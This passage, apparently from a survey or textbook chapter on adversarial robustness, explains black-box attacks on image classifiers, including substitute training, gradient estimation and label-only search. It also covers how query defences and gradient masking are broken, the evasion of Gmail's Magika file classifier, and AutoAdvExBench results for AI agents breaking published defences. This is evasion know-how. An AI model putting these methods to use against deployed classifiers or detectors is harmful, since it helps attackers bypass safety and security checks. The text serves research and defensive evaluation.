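4. For each image x, add a new one at x + λ · sign(∇ₓF(x)), where F is the substitute's output for the recorded label and λ is 0.1. Then return to step 2.
5. After a few rounds, run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the service.

Step 4 picks images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the service's decision boundaries. When the researchers used random noise to choose the new images instead, the substitute failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

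The substitute does not have to be accurate. The researchers started one from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. It reached only 67.00% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 94.97% for MetaMind's model. Even so, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images made with the substitute. Starting from 150 MNIST images instead raised the misclassification rate to 84.24%.

Even logistic regression, a linear model, worked as a substitute for the other two services:

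| Queries used to train the substitute | Amazon's error rate | Google's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |

The refined version extends only a random selection of images in later rounds and periodically reverses the sign of λ.

These attacks were easy because the budget was 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and the models had no defence. With the same budget, between 64% and 69% of the adversarial images transferred on colour photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign.

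Masking the server's gradient does not help, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradient. FGSM failed when run directly on distilled networks, but succeeded through a substitute at every distillation temperature tested. The researchers also tested a network trained on FGSM images with a budget of 0.15. When the attack budget was 0.3, direct FGSM fooled this network 10.12% of the time and transferred FGSM fooled it 38.54% of the time, a gap that suggests masking. Training at 0.3 cut the two rates to 0.91% and 1.31%. The researchers concluded that robustness to larger perturbations stops the transfer attack, but they tested only single-step attacks, which often make networks trained this way look more robust than they are.

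### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the server returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient of the loss. The simplest way is to change one pixel value at a time and see how the probabilities change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image. Twenty steps of PGD would take 61,460 queries.

The attacker needs fewer queries when changing all the values at once, as in the finite-difference attack on k-WTA. The attacker moves the image a small distance in several random directions and records how each move changes the true class's lead over the next-best class. The attacker then weights each direction by the change it caused, averages the results to estimate the gradient of the lead, and moves the image in the opposite direction.

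In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran NES, an attack of this type, with 30 random samples per step for CIFAR-10 and 60 for ImageNet. With one extra query for the unchanged image, 30 directions take 31 queries, about 1% of the number needed to change each value in a CIFAR-10 image separately.

The resulting estimate is poor. If the loss is linear and every pixel value matters equally, 30 directions give the right sign for only about 54% of the values. But about 240 more values still move the right way than the wrong way. Each step uses new directions, so over many steps the errors partly cancel while the useful part accumulates.

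Other attacks use their queries more efficiently. Bandit assumes that the gradient changes little between steps and between neighbouring pixels. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each derivative, which is all FGSM needs. The Square attack tries random square patches without estimating the gradient. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues. The models had no defence, the budget was 0.05, and each attack succeeded on more than 99% of images.

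| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 115 | 74 |
| SignHunter | 213 | 314 |
| Bandit | 213 | 428 |
| NES | 347 | 1,406 |

### Searching with only the top label

A server can also withhold the scores and return only the label. Most small changes to the original image then leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can't use them to estimate the gradient. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and move it towards the original.

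A common method first searches for the decision boundary on the line between the original image and a misclassified one. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the images. At the boundary, tiny changes can flip the label. The attacker submits noisy copies of the boundary image, adds up the noise from those that got a wrong label, and subtracts the noise from those that got the right one. This is the same estimate as in the score-based attack, with the change in score replaced by +1 or −1. The attacker moves in the resulting direction, searches back towards the original, and repeats until the image is within the budget.

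According to Dashtbani and colleagues, attacks without access to scores need thousands of queries per image, compared with dozens for the strongest attacks that use scores. Hiding the scores therefore greatly increases the number of queries needed, but does not prevent the attack.

### Adding noise to the replies

Some customers need the probabilities, so researchers have looked for ways to make the returned scores less useful to attackers. One option is to add random noise to the input, the network's internal features or the logits. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that after an attack with 10,000 queries, an ImageNet network, VGG19, had 22.2% accuracy with noise in the features, 17.8% with noise on the input, and close to zero without a defence. Noise can also change the label the network gives a clean image.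 In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, input noise lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points.

Their own defence, Random Logit Scaling, avoids this loss. For each query, it multiplies all the logits by the same random number m, for example between 0.5 and 10. The order of the classes stays the same, but the probabilities change. With two classes whose logits differ by 2, the server returns 73% for the top class at m = 0.5, 88% at m = 1 and almost 100% at m = 10. An attacker who compares two replies may therefore see a rise or fall caused only by m. On a ResNet-18, the Square attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59.85%, or to 43.05% when m could be as high as 1,000.

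The attacker can average several replies to the same image, as in EOT. Averaging ten replies raised the success rate against the narrower range of m from 40% to 55%. In a separate experiment with 100 replies per image, the rate reached 74%.

An attacker should be able to use fewer queries than averaging requires. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the server returns the scaled logits, and the multiplier m cancels out of any ratio of logit differences. Suppose the three highest logits are 6, 4 and 1. The top class's lead over the second, divided by its lead over the third, is 2/5 = 0.4. If m is 3, the server returns 18, 12 and 3, and the ratio is 6/15, again 0.4. AutoAttack's DLR loss is unaffected by the scale of the logits for the same reason. An attacker could run the Square attack on this ratio with one query per candidate and no averaging. The researchers' adaptive tests covered only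 averaging. If the server returned probabilities instead, their logarithms would give the same ratio, provided none had been rounded to zero.

### Shaping the scores to mislead the search

Other defences distort the scores in a fixed way. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, adjusts the logits so that the loss the attacker measures follows a misleading curve as the true loss changes. One version reverses the slope, which an attacker can defeat by moving in the opposite direction. Another turns the loss into a wave, so that a search for lower values gets stuck in a trough.

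Dashtbani and colleagues designed PendulumAttack to escape those troughs. After a set number of steps without progress, it searches for higher values instead of lower ones, then switches back when it stops making progress upwards. With a limit of ten failed steps, this raised the Square attack's success rate against AAA from 45.80% to 81.42%, but the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

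The advantage of a fixed distortion over a random one is that repeating a query reveals nothing new. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which switches between a high and a low version of the score, rejects random switching because an attacker could repeat the same query until both versions appeared.

### Gradient Confusion

The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also uses a fixed distortion, but calculates it from the model's own gradient. Let f be the top class's lead in the true probabilities, and f̃ its lead in the probabilities that the server returns. The defence looks for replacement probabilities that

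minimise ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩

This inner product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. The top class must stay the same, and the absolute changes to the probabilities must total at most 0.5.

The server cannot solve this exactly, because the gradient of f̃ depends on how the replacement probabilities would change with the image. The designers therefore assume that the logits behind the replacement probabilities respond to the pixels as the original logits do. This gives a target for the derivative of f̃ with respect to the logits, and a numerical optimiser searches for probabilities that match it as closely as possible. If the optimiser changes the top class, the program restores it. On ImageNet, the optimiser adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time.

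The table shows attack success rates for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at a budget of 0.05, with at most 1,000 queries per image:

| Attack | No defence | Random Logit Scaling | AAA | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandit | 98.0% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |

The designers then combined the Square attack with EOT and with PendulumAttack, and ran both on an ImageNet vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

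| Attack | Random Logit Scaling | AAA | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with EOT, ten replies | 36.2% | 21.9% | 24.0% |
| Square with PendulumAttack | 23.6% | 40.5% | 30.1% |

The designers rank the defences by the more successful of two adapted attacks, EOT and PendulumAttack. Gradient Confusion comes first, with a success rate of 30.1% for the attacker. But the plain Square attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against Gradient Confusion on the same network, so neither adaptation helped. This is unsurprising, because EOT is meant for random defences and PendulumAttack for AAA's wave. The designers did not test an attack built for Gradient Confusion.

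### Why averaging removes noise but not a fixed bias

Suppose a change to the image lowers the top class's true lead from 0.50 to 0.48, and the server adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each reply. As with EOT, averaging reduces the noise. The standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two images' leads falls from 0.14 with one reply per image to about 0.004 with 1,000, so the attacker can detect the drop of 0.02.

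Now suppose the server always adds 0.01 to the first lead and 0.06 to the second. It returns 0.51 and 0.54, so the lead appears to rise by 0.03. A thousand repetitions give the same answer, because there is no noise to average out. The attacker has to use another loss, work out the distortion, or ignore the scores.

Gradient Confusion's bias may be too weak to stop a patient attacker. Its designers measured the angle between the true gradient and the one that the returned scores imply. On ten CIFAR-10 images, it averaged about 25 to 28 degrees during a Square attack. A small step 28 degrees away from the true gradient still makes 88% as much progress as a step along it. By the designers' formula, a random search with very small steps would misjudge about 16% of its steps at that angle. On ImageNet, many angles were near 50 degrees, where a small step still makes 64% as much progress.

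These angles suggest that attacks should slow down rather than fail. But the successful Square attacks on CIFAR-10 took only 11 queries on average, out of 1,000 allowed. The search apparently either succeeded almost at once or got stuck, so the average angle probably doesn't explain the whole result. The designers acknowledge that their measurements do not establish the cause.

The distortion also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, above the nominal limit of 0.5. A change of that size moves 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others, which could lower a reported confidence from 95% to 66%.

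### What still gets through

Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion both keep the top label the same for every image. This protects clean accuracy, but every adversarial example for the undefended model also fools the defended one, so transfer attacks work exactly as well as before. Label-only searches and attackers who train a substitute on labels also get the same labels as before. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does little against label-only attacks.

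Query limits can make some attacks impractical, especially those that need thousands of queries per image. But a limit of 1,000 per image would hardly affect the Square attack on an undefended model. A substitute also needs to be trained only once. Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train the refined substitute for Google's model, then made 10,000 adversarial images with it.

A service can also look for suspicious patterns, such as many nearly identical images from one account. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can respond by spreading the queries over several accounts. The extra work may not be worth it for many attackers.

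### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

The researchers also examined a commercial phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, which human experts then had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked closely at a few of the others, they found simple tricks that attackers had known for decades.

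A 2021 phishing contest had similar results. Teams had to get past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out people's time.

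Real systems also surround the model with other checks. Facebook's spam filter had four layers, the first of which were meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Its decisions combined several layers and came after a delay, so an attacker might not know which action had triggered a block. The attacks described above assume a prompt reply to each query. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

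A company that finds a successful evasion may be unable to tell whether the attacker used a gradient. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers themselves say they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, but relies on earlier work by Apruzzese instead of new data.

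Gmail shows how a gradient attack could become worthwhile. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, agree that few real attackers have used gradients, usually because something easier works. They studied Magika, a neural network that identifies the type of an email attachment so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika as open source, and Gmail was using the same weights, which the researchers confirmed by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public version's.

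An attacker could therefore compute gradients on the public copy and use the results against Gmail. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, the researchers showed that such files could get past the whole detection pipeline. They then developed a stronger version that keeps some information secret, and Google deployed it. Against this version, even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

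## How hidden gradients are detected, and how far breaking defences has been automated

Breaking a defence usually requires designing a new attack, which takes skill and time. Researchers have therefore looked for quicker ways to tell whether a high score comes from a robust model or from an attack that failed. Some checks need only the results reported in a paper, while others examine the attack as it runs. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how often AI agents can break a defence on their own.

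### Four warning signs

In their study of the ICLR 2018 defences, Athalye and colleagues listed four results that suggest an attack is not working properly:

- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then keep improving, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones. An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them, so the extra knowledge should never hurt. Thermometer encoding showed this sign when transferred examples beat its designers' own white-box attack.
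- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images. Such an attack can swap the image for one of another class, so it should always succeed. Against Defense-GAN, an unlimited attack failed on at least 70% of images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. If 100,000 random points within the budget include one that fools the model, a search with a useful gradient should have found one too.

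Every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one of these signs, but they warned that the list might not cover every case. Detecting a sign also requires the right comparison. For networks trained on FGSM images, comparing FGSM with PGD does not reveal the masking, but comparing direct one-step attacks with transferred ones does.

### A defence that passed the checklist

Some researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not hide its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample. Its checklist has a fifth sign, that attacks do not become more successful as the budget grows.

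The counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs on every pass. It replaces each value v with v + α·η, where η is normally distributed noise with the same spread as the values in that layer. The network learns the noise strength α during adversarial training. PNI's designers had reported none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They attacked each with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT, averaging 25 gradients per step. These are the accuracies at a budget of 4/255:

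| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Noise in the weights | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in the layer outputs | 82.08% | 67.32% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Noise in the weights seemed to add almost ten points of robustness under plain PGD, but with EOT the noisy network was more than six points worse than the one without noise. Similarly, for a vision transformer, noise appeared to raise accuracy from 27.24% to 31.07% under plain PGD but lowered it to 25.90% with EOT.

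The checklist probably missed PNI because the masking was only partial. PGD still did more damage than FGSM, as it should, and adversarial training had given the network some real robustness. The noise may also have weakened the attack used in training, which would explain why clean accuracy rose while accuracy under the stronger attack fell.

Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' results for the five signs and did not repeat those tests. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but say that even this may not catch every case.

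### Watching the attack as it runs

A paper's final accuracy figures leave out much of what happened during the attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that monitors the attack and reports six kinds of failure, each with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
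| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the attacker's stand-in but not the real defence | A loss that covers the whole defence |
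| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit | A different loss |

One newly identified failure was silent success, in which an attack finds an image that fools the model but returns a later one that doesn't. The versions of PGD in four popular software libraries could all fail this way because they always returned the last image.

The researchers then repeated the original tests of seven defences on 100 images each and applied the suggested fixes. They also ran APGD with each of its two losses. The table shows each defence's accuracy under each attack.

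| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on noise tests | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Detector with a "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

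Neither loss was reliable against every defence. DLR broke distillation completely but did little against the detector based on noise tests, and cross-entropy did the reverse.

Pintor and colleagues picked most of these defences because other researchers had already shown that the original tests were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the indicators catch known mistakes, which is easier than finding new ones. None of the indicators fired on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one with 48% accuracy. Two still fired on k-winners-take-all after the fixes, which suggested that a better attack existed. Tramèr and colleagues had broken an adversarially trained version of that defence almost completely with a finite-difference attack.

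The program also flagged six models that the researchers had expected to be robust. Even with no limit on the perturbation, APGD failed on two to ten of the ten images tested for each model. Pintor and colleagues call these models' test results unreliable. That may be too strong, because a search that gets stuck far from the original image could still work well within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

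Triggering none of the indicators does not prove that a defence is robust either, just as passing its tests does not prove that a program has no bugs. The fixes for the last two indicators also need a person to design a new loss.

RobustBench has a simpler automatic check, based on one of the 2018 signs, that flags a model if the Square attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes another check, which looks for masking before any compute-intensive attack begins. It reports that 92% of the check's alarms were correct, but this figure does not measure how many cases the check misses. It also cites a 2025 finding by Li and others that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

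### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, a researcher usually cannot tell whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove this doubt by changing the network so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, their test works as follows:

1. Pick many random points well inside the perturbation budget and one or more at its edge.
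2. Run them all through the defended network, without its last layer, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that puts the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network.

Each edge point is within the budget and has a different label from the original image, so it is an adversarial example. The test does not change the rest of the network, so whatever obstructed the attack before should still obstruct it. The researchers also rescale the new layer so that its logits are the usual size, because very large logits alone can stop an attack, as happened with distillation.

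The test must not be too easy, so a second attack tries about as many random points as the real attack tries images. If the real attack does no better than the random one, passing the test means little. More inner points make the test harder, and more edge points make it easier.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Eleven of thirteen published defences had been evaluated with attacks that failed the test. Two of the thirteen had not yet been broken, and the test led the researchers to the fault in each. The attack on the CrossMax ensemble later scored 60% on the same test.

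One was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the network itself kept changing while the attack searched for adversarial examples. Fixing those statistics and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100%. The same changes cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

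The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. For detectors, the researchers run the test twice, once with planted examples that the detector accepts and once with examples that it flags. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both runs. The original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

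Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not catch this because its new network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

Some attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defence, which suggests that a stronger attack was still possible. The test also needs changes for models without an ordinary final layer, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

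### Sabre: a fault in one line of code

The Sabre defence filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. The Sabre paper, accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced the defence's accuracy to zero by changing one line of the test code.

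The paper's results contained two warning signs. One model kept about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image plain grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it a checklist of good practice and pictures of the paper.

The faulty line applied BPDA to the filter, which replaced the filter's derivative with 1, although the filter was already differentiable and its real gradient was far more useful. With that line removed and 100 attack steps, accuracy fell to 0% on both MNIST (at a budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255). BPDA, which had recovered the gradient in most earlier cases, therefore hid it in this one.

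Sabre's designers then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each one:

- The second version rounded the pixels with a function that was meant to be differentiable. Because of a mistake, it returned the rounded value minus a small multiple of x, so its slope was negative almost everywhere and PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini added BPDA, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. The designers had not released a CIFAR-10 model, so Carlini had to train one with their code.
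- The third version rounded the inputs of the denoising network to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and gave an apparent accuracy of 90%. Carlini switched the rounding off during the attack and back on for the final test. Accuracy fell to 0%.
- The fourth version had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The paper does not establish why the gradient pointed the wrong way.

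The designers replied that Sabre filters more strongly when an input is noisier, which could explain why accuracy rose under attack. They also said they had left attacks built specifically for Sabre to future work. They agreed that adversarial examples must exist at 0.5 but said that a given attack might not find them. That is true, but it means the 92.66% measured the weakness of the attack.

### Thirteen defences and the case against automation

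By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In the survey that included k-winners-take-all, Tramèr and colleagues examined whether these attacks were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, selecting each defence to illustrate a different idea, and did not drop any after seeing the results. They read each defence's paper and code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, and built a new attack step by step. They also described the attempts that did not work. All thirteen defences lost much of their claimed robustness, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

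Their general advice is to start with plain gradient descent and add complications only when it fails. Six more specific lessons recur:

- Attack the whole defence. One ensemble took a majority vote among three networks. Averaging their probabilities instead gave the attacker a usable gradient and cut accuracy to 1.5%.
- Find the part that matters. One classifier combined four loss terms, but only one had much influence on its decisions. An attack on that term, adjusted to get past a detector, left 1% accuracy.
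- Choose a goal that is easy to optimise. To get past a detector that examined the logits, the researchers copied the logits of a clean image from another class. Accuracy fell to 17%, and to 0% with EOT.
- Make sure that a better loss means a better attack. One defence had a separate detector for each class, and its designers' attack tried to fool all of them at once. Fooling only the detector for the predicted class was enough, and lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.
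- Try other settings and other attacks. One ensemble's accuracy fell from 48% to 26% when PGD took steps three times as large, and to 10% with 250 steps. Three repetitions left 7%, and a different attack left none.
- Use a strong attack in adversarial training. Otherwise the combined defence can end up weaker than adversarial training alone, as happened with k-winners-take-all.

Hidden gradients were only part of the problem. The ensemble that fell from 48% to zero had usable gradients, but its designers had stopped their attack after ten small steps. Some of the defences kept a little robustness. One that rebuilds images from randomly chosen pixels still had 15% accuracy after the new attack.

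Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated". AutoAttack had been run on four of the defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. They also argued informally that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

That argument rules out a single fixed attack that works on every defence, but not a program that reads each defence and writes a new attack for it, as a researcher would.

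### AI agents as attackers

AI agents can now attempt three of the survey's themes: reading the code, finding the weak part and choosing a new loss. These agents are language models that can run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they can break published defences. Tramèr worked on both the survey and this paper.

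The researchers selected 211 varied defences with public code from almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in ten years. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The researchers then added 24 teaching versions of real defences, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse, from a Google course on testing robustness.

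An agent may receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, with changes that stay within the standard perturbation budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half its clean accuracy.

| Agent | Real implementations broken | Teaching versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
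| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

No agent can score 100% if the set contains a truly robust model. The network by Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would narrowly count as unbroken.

General-purpose coding agents had broken none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real implementations to run in the required form, made 22 of those differentiable, and then produced a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with an invented gradient that was the sum of the pixels. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix.

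The models also failed to break any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. Giving an agent the paper that described a defence did not help, and sometimes made it do worse. Even giving it a published attack on the same defence made little difference.

These scores are out of date. *AutoAdvExBench* appeared in 2025, and nobody seems to have published results on it for models from 2026. The latest model in the public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

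*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a "step-change" over earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. Ordinary software flaws are different from hidden gradients, but both tasks require an agent to understand and run unfamiliar code. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures came at that stage, so current agents would probably score much higher on *AutoAdvExBench*. The 11 defences for which the agent had a gradient but no working attack would be a better test of the 2020 claim, because breaking them requires the kind of judgement that Tramèr and colleagues thought no tool could supply.
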